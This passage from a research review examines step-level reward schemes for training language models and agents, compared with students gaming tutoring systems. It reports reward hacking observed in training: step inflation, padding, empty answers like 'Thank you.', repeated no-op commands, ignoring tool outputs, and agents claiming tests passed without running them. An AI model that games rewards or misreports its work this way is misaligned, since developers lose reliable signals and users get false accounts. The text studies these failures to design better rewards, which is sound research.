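They also argue mathematically that the benefit could be much larger on hard problems. Suppose a problem has H steps, with two options at each step and only one correct path. A model that learns only from complete solutions needs on the order of 2^H / H attempts, while one that gets credit for the correct steps at the start of each attempt needs on the order of H, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 steps, that is roughly 50,000 attempts compared with 20. However, the proof assumes that every step is either on the path to the solution or wrong. It therefore leaves out detours, which are correct steps that don't lead toward the solution, and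 a PRM that checks correctness would reward them.

### Why the model split its work into more steps

The first version of VPPO rewarded the entire good prefix, and the model began writing more and shorter steps, which Liu and colleagues call *step inflation*. They ask the model to number its steps, and a program counts whatever follows each "Step" marker as one step. In one example, a model trained this way used 26 steps for a short algebra question about two linear functions. Several steps only restated the question or announced the next operation. With the later version of the reward, the model used four steps.

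The model has an incentive to end steps early because the PRM accepts or rejects each step as a whole. Suppose a failed answer has 400 tokens of correct steps, followed by a long step with 100 tokens of correct equation setup and then a mistake. The PRM rejects the whole long step, so the correct setup gets the negative advantage. If the model writes the same mathematics but ends the step after the setup, those 100 tokens join the good prefix, and training reinforces them along with the decision to end the step there.

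To counter this, Liu and colleagues leave the end of the prefix unrewarded, cutting off as many tokens as the question contains. If the question in the example has 100 tokens, the cut removes the new short step. Splitting still brings credit to the 100 tokens before it, but the split itself no longer earns anything. With this change, the number of steps stayed roughly stable during training.

Accuracy improved as well:

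| What earns the prefix reward, with Qwen3-4B-Base | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (GRPO) | 33.7% |
| The whole good prefix | 34.4% |
| All but a tenth of the answer's length | 34.5% |
| All but the last 200 tokens | 34.9% |
| All but as many tokens as the question has | 35.4% |

Trimming therefore accounts for more than half of VPPO's gain on this model. It also removes some false steps when the PRM marks the error too late, which may be another reason it helps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using the question's length as the cut has no special justification and is unlikely to be best everywhere. Trimming is also specific to this way of numbering steps, and agents can pad their work in other ways.

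### Does a correct opening bring the solution closer?

VPPO's reward makes most sense if a correct opening raises the model's chance of success. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 30 questions of AIME 2025. A partly trained model attempted each question 32 times. The researchers then cut each wrong answer at its first error and sampled 32 new endings from each correct opening. On eight questions, all 32 original attempts had failed but at least one new ending succeeded. The reverse happened on one question.

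Liu and colleagues conclude that the model often fails because its solution goes off track, not because it lacks knowledge. But their comparison gives the model far more tries from the prefixes than from scratch. A question with 32 failed attempts can have up to 32 prefixes, and 32 endings from each make 1,024 tries. If the model solves a question 0.2% of the time from scratch, it has a 6% chance of at least one success in 32 tries and an 87% chance in 1,024. Extra tries alone make a large difference in their other results too. After GRPO training, the same base model solved 38% of AIME questions within 32 attempts and 50% within 128. Success on the eight questions could therefore come from extra tries as much as from good openings.

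Yang and colleagues ran a more even comparison, with 32 tries from each kind of starting point. They used 334 competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed 128 times in a row. The same model then compared its failed answer with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step and wrote a single replacement for it. Yang and colleagues discarded any replacement that contained the final answer.

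| Where the model started | Problems solved at least once | Successful tries |
|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 40 | 0.10% |
| After the correct prefix | 31 | 0.07% |
| After the prefix and the original error | 29 | 0.07% |
| After the prefix and a correction written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| After the prefix and a correction written with it | 80 | 1.56% |

The two columns can't both come from 32 tries per problem, because 40 solved problems would mean a success rate of at least 0.37%. The team presumably averaged over several failed answers per problem. On either measure, though, starting from the correct prefix was no better than starting from scratch, and keeping the error in made almost no difference. The correction did help, raising the success rate about twentyfold.

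On such problems every attempt in a group would normally fail, which is when VPPO gives a good prefix its highest advantage, +0.33. At least for this model, those prefixes were correct but not useful. The result doesn't contradict VPPO's gains on easier questions, but it weakens the claim that prefix credit is most valuable where no other method works.

The prefix did matter when Yang and colleagues trained the model to imitate the corrections. They compared four versions on 235 problems:

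| What the model imitated | Problems solved | Successful tries |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix and correction, if the correction had led to a success | 202 | 7.7% |
| Prefix and correction, without that filter | 196 | 5.1% |
| Correction only | 162 | 2.9% |
| Prefix, correction and the successful ending | 111 | 2.3% |

Yang and colleagues say the prefix matters because a correction only makes sense after the opening the model wrote it for. If the model opens differently, it will make different mistakes. This is a reason to train on the prefix even if doing so doesn't raise the chance of success by itself. They suspect that imitating the ending hurts because it leaves the model less room to explore in later training.

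After this imitation stage and ordinary GRPO, the model's accuracy was almost 14 percentage points higher than the original model's on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, a set at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. That amounts to five or six problems, and the gain includes whatever GRPO would have added alone. Yang and colleagues also compared InT with other ways of using reference solutions, but not with a PRM-based method such as VPPO, because no good PRM existed for their model. InT needs a reference solution for each problem, which many mathematics collections provide. For a coding agent, an accepted software fix could perhaps serve as the reference solution.

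### Imitating failed runs without the bad steps

Imitation training methods for agents usually handle errors by *masking*, which leaves a bad step in the context but doesn't train the model to reproduce it. Unlike cutting the attempt at the first error, masking keeps the later steps, including any in which the agent corrects the error.

Slinko and colleagues applied this to failed software repairs by a stronger model. A critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, read each run without knowing the result and labelled the harmful steps. A 32-billion-parameter student then imitated the rest. The table gives its success rate on SWE-bench Verified after training on different sets of runs:

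| Runs that the student imitated | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 27.7% |
| 5,000 failed, with harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, no masking | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful, and 5,000 failed with masking | 32.2% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, masking in both | 29.4% |

Training on failed runs alone raised the student's score from 7.0% to 27.7%. In a blog post about the method, *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, JetBrains Research explains that a student learns how to reason and use tools from a stronger teacher even when the teacher fails. An agent that trains on its own failures, as in reinforcement learning, doesn't get this benefit because it can already produce those early steps.

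Adding masked failures to the successful runs gained 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. The interval seems to be based on repeated tests of one trained model for each training setup. Slinko and colleagues found that two models trained the same way from different random seeds differ by about 1.1 points on average, so the gain could be due to the choice of seed. The evidence from training on failed runs alone is a little firmer because they trained several models. The two with masking scored 29.8% and 29.5%, and the three without it scored 28.8%, 27.7% and 29.1%.

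The critic was also weak. On 444 steps with human labels, it caught 28% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the steps it flagged were not harmful. The student therefore still imitated most of the mistakes. The score fell by 2.8 points when the masks also covered successful runs, where the critic flagged only 4% of the steps. That is a surprisingly large effect for so few steps, and it could mean that the critic masked useful work or that these scores vary more than the confidence interval suggests.

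*SWE-Lego* uses error messages instead of a critic to decide which steps to mask, ignoring errors that appear when the agent reproduces a bug or runs tests. Without the masks, success on SWE-bench Verified fell by 2.0 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 2.2 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. Adding about 4,000 failed runs in which the agent had found the right file but not the right fix raised the smaller model's score from 41.0% to 42.2%. The project selected these runs by checking them against the accepted fix, without locating any errors. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar mask for badly formatted commands in successful runs. Imitating those runs raised success from about 11% to 20%, but there was no unmasked version for comparison.

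In *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined masking with corrections. A teacher model checked a smaller agent's actions and, after each error, wrote a reflection and a better action. Across a shop, a household game and simulated science experiments, the average reward was 0.624 without these corrected runs, 0.665 with them and 0.672 when training also masked the errors. Most of the improvement came from the corrections, as in InT. On household tasks resembling those in training, masking the errors lowered the score from 0.816 to 0.716. The team suggests that the game tolerates wrong actions, so an agent that has learned from some of them may explore more widely.

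JetBrains Research mentions the direct alternative of keeping only the steps before the first mistake, but reports no test of it. So none of these imitation experiments shows whether training on those steps alone would have worked as well as training on a masked run.

### Penalizing errors instead of rewarding the prefix

FAULT assigns credit during reinforcement learning based on the agent's own review of each attempt. After seeing the result, the agent lists its errors, each with a category, a step number and an exact quotation from that step. A program discards any entry whose quotation isn't in the step. This catches invented quotations, but the agent can still quote a step accurately and misdiagnose the error.

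Zhu and colleagues then estimate how serious each category of error is by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Errors that are more common in the failures get more weight. The method uses these weights to calculate a total penalty for each attempt, then divides that penalty among the diagnosed steps. A cap ensures that every step of a successful attempt scores higher than every step of a failed one.

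This still gives some credit to the other steps. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail after 30 steps, and each contains one diagnosed error with a penalty of 0.3. The average over all steps is −0.01, so the errors get an advantage of −0.29 and every other step gets +0.01. In the billing run, steps 1 to 3 would get a tiny reward, and so would any undiagnosed step after the error. An agent that did nothing useful but made no recognisable mistake would also be slightly rewarded.

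In ALFWorld, a 4-billion-parameter agent trained with FAULT solved 91.0% of new tasks. From the same starting model, GiGPO reached 80.6% and GRPO 71.6%. That model had already learned to imitate a stronger model's diagnoses, and without this preparation GRPO reached only 49.3%. In WebShop, FAULT scored 88.5 and GiGPO 83.5, but FAULT trained on partial scores that GiGPO didn't use. When agents answered questions in at most four steps, FAULT did worse than both other methods, with 43.8% against 46.5% and 45.7%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that step-level credit matters more in longer tasks, which is plausible, but the three environments differ in much more than task length.

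It is less clear that the gain comes from finding the right step. Before reinforcement learning, the agent placed the main error within two steps of the teacher's mark 48% of the time, below the team's target of 60%. In 300 failed attempts from training, the most heavily penalized step matched an independent AI judge's choice in 82 cases with FAULT and 21 with GiGPO, but agreement with the judge doesn't show that the step lowered the agent's chance of success. A version that spread the penalty over all steps scored 77.6%, but it differed from FAULT in several other ways. Keeping the penalty constant, instead of raising and then lowering it during training, reduced the score to 79.1%. Because the score depends this much on the schedule, the experiment can't isolate the value of locating errors.

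### Using the prefix only as a starting point

MiRL trains agents that work in the command line. Tian and colleagues had a 4-billion-parameter agent attempt 2,017 tasks while a larger model checked each step. When the checker flagged a step, a teacher replaced it so the attempt could continue and reveal further errors. Another model grouped the 12,746 flagged steps, and eight common habits, such as claiming that tests had passed without running them, accounted for 52% of the steps.

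The team then picked 640 prefixes that ended just before one of these habits and reran their commands in a fresh copy of the environment. Only 219 produced exactly the same outputs, and the agent trained from those. It made 16 attempts from the end of each prefix. The steps in the prefix earned no reward, and the new steps earned one only if the final tests passed and a judge confirmed that the agent had avoided the habit in the first five of them.

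On Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 command-line tasks, the score rose and fell as the team added the parts of the method:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary outcome reward on 189 random tasks | 43.4% |
| The same on the 189 tasks with usable prefixes | 37.4% |
| Attempts begin at the prefixes | 45.3% |
| The reward also requires avoiding the habit | 51.8% |

Starting from the prefixes added 7.9 points, but most of that gain only offset the harder tasks, leaving it 1.9 points ahead of ordinary training on random tasks. The requirement to avoid the habit added another 6.5 points. The full method beat a published model (47.4%) trained on a pool of 14,600 tasks, while using 35% as many attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the two were close, at 21.1% and 20.2% over 16 test runs. Tian and colleagues trained each version once and used the Lite scores to choose which checkpoint to report, so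 the Lite results are probably somewhat inflated.

As with other restarts, mistakes in marking the error do limited harm. But the reward is hard to earn, and in 42% of the groups no attempt earned it.

### From written solutions to agents

The mathematics results depend on errors that a PRM can find fairly well. On ProcessBench, VPPO marked the first error too late in 7% of failed solutions. Judges are much less reliable with agents, and in Shen and colleagues' coding runs, crediting every step before the judge's mark would often have rewarded the decisive step. Unlike a first error in mathematics, a decisive step need not be false, but reinforcing the step that ruined the attempt harms training either way.

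Even with more accurate marks, agents would still differ from written solutions in another way. A written solution consists mostly of claims, and in an ordinary problem a chain of true claims often leads toward the answer, whereas an agent can take valid actions indefinitely without finishing the task. The closest test of VPPO's idea in agents is still the one by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in which rewarding the turns before the first error backfired in two of three environments. The agent methods with better results don't use that rule. FAULT concentrates its signal on errors, MiRL rewards only what happens after the prefix, and the masking methods copy a stronger agent. Their success supports using failed attempts, but it isn't evidence for rewarding good prefixes.

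Some fairly small experiments would settle more. Researchers could compare VPPO with a version that rewards the first third of every failed answer without using a PRM. If that version did as well, the location of the error wouldn't matter much. Slinko and colleagues could train one student on runs cut at the first mistake and another on runs with the same number of steps masked at random. The most direct test for agents would use MiRL's prefixes, because the team could restart from the same 219 points with and without a reward for the steps that led there.

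## Which habits do students and agents learn when single steps earn credit?

Many tutoring systems let a student retry a step as often as necessary and immediately mark each attempt red or green. If the step is a menu with four options, a student who tries them in turn needs 2.5 clicks on average and at most four. Researchers call this *gaming the system*, which means getting steps right by exploiting feedback and hints instead of working out the answer. In 2004, Baker, Corbett and Koedinger wrote about how to detect it.

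### Guessing until the step turns green

*What Makes Problem-Solving Practice Effective?* (Borchers, Carvalho and colleagues, 2023) compared practice in a tutor called Mathtutor with practice on paper. Each of 97 students at an American school did some exercises on linear graphs in the tutor and others on paper. Two assistants then typed the paper answers into the tutor so the same program evaluated both.

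In the same amount of time, students got an average of 98 steps right in the tutor and 45 on paper. The tutor helped them when they were stuck and didn't let them move on until every step was correct. Yet they learned no more from it. Test scores rose by an average of 13 percentage points after practice in the tutor and 15 after practice on paper.

Gaming may explain part of this. A detection program looked for signs such as rapid attempts and heavy use of hints, and its results differed greatly between the three units:

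| Unit | Steps with gaming | Gain after tutor practice | Gain after paper practice | Correlation between correct steps in the tutor and gain on a computer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading values from a graph | 0% | 8 points | 10 points | 0.34 |
| Plotting lines and finding equations | 8% | 13 points | 6 points | 0.42 |
| Interpreting graphs without numbers | 27% | 17 points | 27 points | −0.10 |

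In the unit with the most gaming, paper worked better than the tutor, and students who got more steps right in the tutor didn't learn more. Borchers and colleagues suggest that three conditions combined there: students answered through menus, the tutor immediately showed whether a choice was right, and the material was so hard that students had scored only about 3% on it beforehand. The paper version also offered choices, but students who guessed didn't find out whether they were right.

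This evidence is only suggestive. The advantage of paper in the third unit had a p-value of 0.039, which is not significant after the correction for three comparisons that the team's plan required. The researchers who built the detector had validated it on a different tutor. Students who gamed more learned less, by about 0.13 standard deviations for each standard deviation of gaming, but being lost may have caused students both to game more and to learn less.

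Guessing doesn't always produce a correct step, either. Ranganathan, VanLehn and van de Sande (2014), in *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?*, recorded students who talked aloud while solving physics problems in Andes. Students who asked for help after a red entry tended to learn or recall something. Those who kept retrying without a hint tended not to learn anything or correct the mistake. Andes users type their equations, so they have far more wrong options to try than they would with a menu.

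### Feedback during the work and marks afterwards

A tutor could discourage guessing by giving feedback only on finished answers, but students would lose a lot of useful help. VanLehn, Milner and colleagues tested an algebra word-problem tutor that judges each step. Students did 0.84 standard deviations better with it than with a program that judged only answers. The answer-based program used only commercial software, so the two programs probably differed in more than the timing of feedback. VanLehn reports in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that tutoring systems with feedback on steps are about 0.75 standard deviations more effective than no tutoring, and that human tutors are only slightly better.

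Students can still get too much help with steps. Novice human tutors sometimes give so many prompts that their students make fewer errors but also learn less. Some tutoring programs make help easy to get. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor offers a hint after two wrong steps in a row, and SQL-Tutor gives more information each time a student submits an answer, as VanLehn describes. Both policies help students who are stuck, but a student could also enter wrong answers on purpose to get help.

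Many teachers who mark written exams give *follow-through marks* for steps that correctly follow from an earlier error. Suppose a student turns 5x + 6 = 7x into 5x + 6 + 7x = 0, then writes 12x = −6 and x = −0.5. The student loses a mark for the sign error but keeps the marks for combining the terms and dividing.

Follow-through credit is fair in an exam because the marks measure what the student can do. A training reward also changes what the agent will do next time. In the billing run, the edit in step 5 followed correctly from the wrong diagnosis in step 4. Follow-through credit for that edit would strengthen the agent's editing skills but also encourage it to act on untested diagnoses.

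### What models have learned to do for step rewards

Researchers have seen most of the following habits develop during training. They anticipated others and tried to prevent them in advance.

| Habit | What the model was rewarded for | Observed in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding needless steps | The sum of a PRM's scores for all steps | Yes |
| Planning without solving | The sum of a PRM's scores for all steps | Yes |
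| Writing everything as one step | PRM scores minus an average for each step | Yes |
| Giving an empty or irrelevant answer | PRM scores, with no check of the final answer | Yes |
| Repeating early steps | Partial credit for milestones | Only anticipated |
| Stopping before the task is finished | Partial credit for milestones | Anticipated, with one ambiguous case |
| Rerunning commands that change nothing | A judge's approval of each stage of the work | Yes |
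| Calling tools and ignoring the results | Correct format and final answer | Yes |

The last habit developed without any credit for steps, so step rewards aren't the only way to teach an agent to take steps without regard to whether they help.

### Adding needless steps

In an early example, *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes training a small model on mathematics problems with a reward for the correct answer plus a PRM's score for every step. The scores were positive and were added together, so each extra step increased the total.

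The model learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Much later, it wrote single words and an emoji as steps, and even the word "nothing" scored 0.13. The whole answer scored 146, while a five-step solution could have earned at most 5 from the process reward model.

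The PRM's training labels may have contributed. Gao and colleagues labelled each step by whether any of eight restarts from it succeeded. A step that adds nothing leaves the model's chances of success unchanged, so it usually gets the same label as the useful step before it.

Accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 24.9% to 30.6% after training on final answers alone. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after the first pass through the data, and performance declined further after that.

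Gao and colleagues tried two remedies, which they call Clip and Delta. If s_k is the PRM's score after step k and η is a chosen threshold, the rewards are

$$\text{Clip:}\quad r_k = \min(s_k - \eta,\ 0) \qquad\qquad \text{Delta:}\quad r_k = s_k - s_{k+1}$$

With Clip, a good step earns zero and a poor one loses something, so extra steps can't increase the total. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score, except that the second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets only the reward for the answer. Adding up the step rewards from any step onwards therefore cancels the later scores and leaves only that step's own score. For example, if the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, their rewards are 0.1, −0.15 and 0.95, which add up to 0.9. Inserting ten more steps after the first would not change that total.

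Using both remedies raised accuracy to 31.4%, less than one point above training on final answers alone. The remedies prevented a large drop in accuracy, but the PRM still improved this model only slightly. A fixed penalty per step was less reliable. In tests, some artificially padded solutions still earned more reward than the originals.

VPPO's step inflation came from ending steps just before a mistake, not from adding up scores.

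### Planning without solving

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Summation* that adding up step scores can also teach a model to plan a solution and never carry it out. The problem was which steps got the credit. Padding didn't automatically raise the total, because the process reward model (PRM) could give negative scores.

In reinforcement learning, an action usually gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an answer to a problem about rotating a complex number, in which three steps of planning precede six steps of solution. They propose a rule that values an answer by its worst step instead. The last column shows the strict form of that rule, before the method subtracts the average of other attempts:

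| Step | PRM score | Credit if scores are added | Credit under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

If training adds the scores, it strongly encourages the planning and discourages every step of the solution, including step 4, which the PRM rated highly. The model can then raise its total by planning and stopping there.

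The minimum rule, used in a method called PURE, gives step t the credit

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where r_t is the PRM's score for step t, n is the number of steps and w is the worst step. More good steps can't raise the minimum, so padding earns nothing. In practice, PURE uses a smoother version that gives low scores more weight. In this example, the smoother version assigned the largest penalty to step 5, the first mistake.

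This is close to the opposite of crediting a good opening, because all the steps before the worst one share its low score. Cheng and colleagues argue that those steps led the model to the point where it made the mistake. Subtracting the average of other attempts reduces this penalty, since a good opening can still get positive credit if the other attempts contained worse mistakes.

Training with added scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Training with the minimum rule used no correct answers, stayed stable for more than 200 steps and raised the average to 49.3. Training on correct answers alone raised it to 48.3 and took about three times as many steps as the minimum rule to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

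### One step, or none

The minimum rule didn't stop the model from finding other shortcuts. In one version of the method, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward once for every step. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step answer loses 1.0 and a one-step answer loses 0.1. The model learned to write the whole solution as one very long step, which left the PRM with no separate steps to score. Calculating the average over tokens instead of steps fixed this.

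A more persistent habit was to write nothing useful. The model gave answers such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or left the answer empty. The PRM scores steps from left to right, without information about whether more steps follow. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it got a high score. The habit appeared in every experiment that used only the PRM, starting at training step 270 in the main one.

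Checking some final answers helped. Cheng and colleagues gave the training program the correct answers to about 800 of the 8,000 problems and used only the PRM's scores for the rest. Training remained stable, and the average benchmark score rose to 53.3. Most of that gain came from one competition, AMC 2023, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four benchmarks rose by only 0.6 points. The two smaller or less specialised models also improved, by 2 and 3 points. The version that added up scores still collapsed at step 25, even with a tenth of the answers checked.

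Checking answers also has a weakness. In another run, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions, which the checker accepted because they still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues tried treating highly repetitive solutions as wrong, but the model then repeated itself in ways that their repetition measure didn't detect.

### Stopping at partial credit

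In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) designed a reward to keep the model from repeating early steps that earn credit or stopping once it had earned enough, two habits they expected. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition problem, which was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The answer is 117. A larger model judged whether each attempt had reached five milestones, from setting up the algebra to noticing that one solution had been counted twice.

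If every milestone earned 0.15, a model that stopped after three would already have 0.45. Clay and colleagues therefore made the later milestones worth more:

| Milestones reached | Total with equal credit | Total with rising credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

The correct answer earned 1. A wrong answer that repeated itself lost 0.3, and one without a properly marked final answer lost 0.5. Clay and colleagues don't report how often the model repeated itself or what happened without these penalties, so the experiment doesn't show that the penalties were necessary.

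It does show how much partial credit can help when success is rare. The model solved the problem in 4% of attempts before training, 10% after training with credit for the final answer alone, and 92% after training with credit for milestones. The model was tested on the problem it had trained on, and the milestones were written for that problem, so this was close to a best case.

One version of the model may have learned to earn partial credit without solving the problem. Clay and colleagues had first trained it to avoid the correct answer. When they then gave it credit for milestones, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never solved the problem. They see this as a sign that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. However, the answer 118, which results from counting one solution twice, also earned exactly 0.6, so the model could have earned almost all of its reward by learning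 to give that answer.

In a simpler task, the model had to reproduce a film quotation and got more partial reward the closer its text was to the original. A model that already knew the quotation did worse with this reward than with a reward given only for the exact words. Clay and colleagues suggest that the partial reward for near misses was too high.

### Running the same command again

Coding agents can repeat actions as well as lines of mathematics. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, had an agent write a plan for each task and rewarded it for completing stages of that plan, such as reproducing a bug or checking a fix. Code verified some of the conditions for completing a stage, and a language model judged the rest.

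One condition could require repeated attempts to fix and retest the program. An agent could appear to meet it by running the same test command several times without changing anything in between. Wang and colleagues therefore added a penalty for actions that fit certain patterns, including:

- running the same command three times in a row;
- running a command that does nothing, such as one that only waits;
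- printing fixed text that neither inspects nor changes anything;
- taking a step without any action before the task is finished;
- repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed.

These checks can only take credit away. If the program had rewarded varied commands instead, the agent could have earned more by adding unnecessary ones.

The agent did develop the habit when Wang and colleagues removed the penalty. After 30 training steps, it ran 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model, and it solved 49.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.0% before training. With the penalty, it almost never repeated commands in this way and solved 56.0%, so it improved less than half as much without the penalty.

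This is some of the most direct evidence that a step reward can change an agent's habits, but it comes from a short comparison. The same rules determined both the penalty and the repetition count, and an agent could satisfy them by running kinds of pointless commands that nobody had listed. The rules can also penalise sensible work, such as rerunning a test that fails only some of the time.

Wang and colleagues had another AI model review almost 6,000 of their judge's decisions about stages, and it disagreed with 4.8% of them. Even if the judge's average error rate is low, an agent could still learn to exploit its errors.

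### Calling tools and ignoring the results

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a research agent that could search the web, open pages, consult a knowledge graph or search a local collection of documents. Its reward depended on writing tool calls in the correct format and answering correctly, but not on whether the agent used what the tools returned.

Web searches came to make up 94.6% of the agent's tool calls, and it rarely opened the pages it found. This could simply have been a poor strategy, so a second test gives stronger evidence. Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content". The agent then wrote that it had found the information and went on to the next check. They say they saw this consistently, but give one example rather than a rate.

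As part of their remedy, the agent must state after each result whether it was helpful and, if so, cite the documents it will use. It earns credit if the statement and citations are consistent. With this rule alone, an agent could easily earn full credit by calling every result unhelpful and citing nothing.

A further reward tests whether the agent's judgement depends on the text. For a result that the agent called helpful, the program replaces the cited documents with irrelevant ones and measures how the probability of the word "yes" changes. If q is the probability with the original text and q′ the probability with the replacement, the reward is

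$$R = q - q'$$

An agent whose probability drops from 0.9 to 0.3 earns a reward of 0.6, and one whose probability stays the same earns nothing. If the agent called a result unhelpful, the program inserts a relevant passage and rewards the agent if the probability rises.

An agent trained this way answered 67.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 61.7% for the agent with the original reward and the same tools. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the figures were 78.0% and 67.4%. When Ma and colleagues replaced the search results with "content", the agent with the new reward called them unhelpful and tried another tool.

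The test checks whether the agent can recognise a relevant document, but not whether the agent's reasoning depends on it. An agent could correctly call a page helpful, cite it and then answer from memory. For another part of the reward, a model judges whether the cited documents support the final answer, but an answer from memory can pass that check too.

### How far the comparison with students goes

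Students and models both find ways to satisfy whatever the program checks, so the number of approved steps can stop reflecting progress. Menus with instant feedback let students get steps right without understanding them, and a process reward model (PRM) lets a model earn credit without solving the problem. The students in Borchers's study got more than twice as many steps right in the tutor without learning more, and Gao's model earned a very large total reward as its accuracy fell.

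Difficult tasks may make these habits more likely. Students gamed most in the unit they knew least about, probably because guessing was easier than learning the material. A model that almost never succeeds also gets more reward from partial credit than from final answers. This would be a concern for prefix credit because developers want it most for tasks that agents keep failing. But nobody has directly tested whether these habits develop faster on harder tasks.

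Students also have motives that the program doesn't control. VanLehn considers engagement the most important factor in classroom learning. A student may guess to finish early, or ask for help to get a good grade. A review of hundreds of experiments found that even praise slightly lowered performance, by 0.17 standard deviations. A reward in training, by contrast, changes the model's behaviour directly.

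A correct guess also affects students and models differently. A student who clicks through a menu knows the answer was a guess and may still read the explanation. The main loss is a missed chance to practise. A model that gets credit for a lucky or empty step becomes more likely to repeat it, and the habit can completely replace its other behaviour. Students gamed about a quarter of the steps in the worst unit of the tutoring study, whereas the mathematics model eventually stopped answering questions.

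One remedy may carry over from teaching. Tutors give beginners many prompts and a lot of feedback, then gradually withdraw both as the students improve. Early in training, Ma and colleagues similarly reward answers that the evidence supports, then shift the reward towards correct answers as the agent gets better. In their experiments, training progressed more slowly and ended at a lower level when the balance between the two rewards was fixed.

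It is harder to shift the reward towards successes on tasks that the agent never completes. But outcome rewards on some tasks may restrain bad habits on others. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, only one in ten problems had an outcome reward, but that was enough to keep the model from giving empty answers. Developers could try the same with agents by mixing tasks that the agent sometimes completes with tasks on which only its early steps earn credit.

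## Can credit for prefixes make an agent prefer a worse plan?

Credit for early steps can lead an agent to prefer a worse plan even when every credited step is valid and the agent never pads its work. A plan that tends to fail late gets this credit more often than one that fails early, so it can have a higher average reward even though it succeeds less often.

### How the worse plan can earn more

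Suppose a plan succeeds with probability p, and success earns a reward of 1. When the plan fails, it earns a credit of α with probability c and nothing otherwise. Its expected reward is

$$E = p + \alpha\, c\,(1 - p)$$

Plan A succeeds 30% of the time and always completes its opening steps, even when it fails, so c = 1. Plan B succeeds 50% of the time but completes none of its opening steps when it fails, so c = 0.

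| Credit for a late failure (α) | Plan A earns | Plan B earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The order flips when 0.3 + 0.7α exceeds 0.5, which happens once α is above about 0.29. For any two plans of which B succeeds more often, A earns more when

$$\alpha > \frac{p_B - p_A}{c_A(1-p_A) - c_B(1-p_B)}$$

The denominator measures how much more often plan A ends in a failure that earns credit. If it is zero or negative, no amount of credit makes A look better. Some other pairs of plans show what the threshold depends on:

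| Plan A | Plan B | A earns more once α exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 30%, c = 1 | Succeeds 50%, c = 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Succeeds 30%, c = 0.8 | Succeeds 50%, c = 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Succeeds 0%, c = 1 | Succeeds 40%, c = 0 | 0.40 |
| Succeeds 2%, c = 1 | Succeeds 10%, c = 0 | 0.08 |

If failures of both plans are equally likely to earn credit, the threshold is 1/c, which is never below 1, so the better plan stays ahead as long as a failure is worth less than a success. Credit can favour the worse plan when the two plans fail at different points. This risk is greatest on hard tasks, which are also where developers most want prefix credit. When the success rates are 2% and 10%, even a credit of 0.1 favours the worse plan.

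The formula applies to VPPO, which sets α to 0.5, if c is the chance that a plan's first step falls in the rewarded part of a failed attempt. VPPO improved accuracy in mathematics, so such reversals can't have dominated there. This may be because different approaches to a competition problem tend to fail at similar points.

This calculation is idealised because it treats the agent as choosing between two plans whose success rates never change. In real training, an agent that keeps choosing plan A also practises A's difficult last steps. If practice raised A's success rate above 50%, the early preference for A would have been useful, and an outcome reward might never have produced that preference.

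Tasks resemble the example when one plan starts with routine work and another with the difficult part. For instance, a coding agent moving a program to a new database could first rewrite forty simple queries and then get stuck on one that needs a feature the new database lacks. Or it could try that query first and find out immediately whether the approach works. Engineers often recommend trying the difficult part first because an early failure wastes less work, but prefix credit rewards a late failure more. Rewarding each milestone only once doesn't remove the problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can't accumulate but can still change which trajectories training favors.

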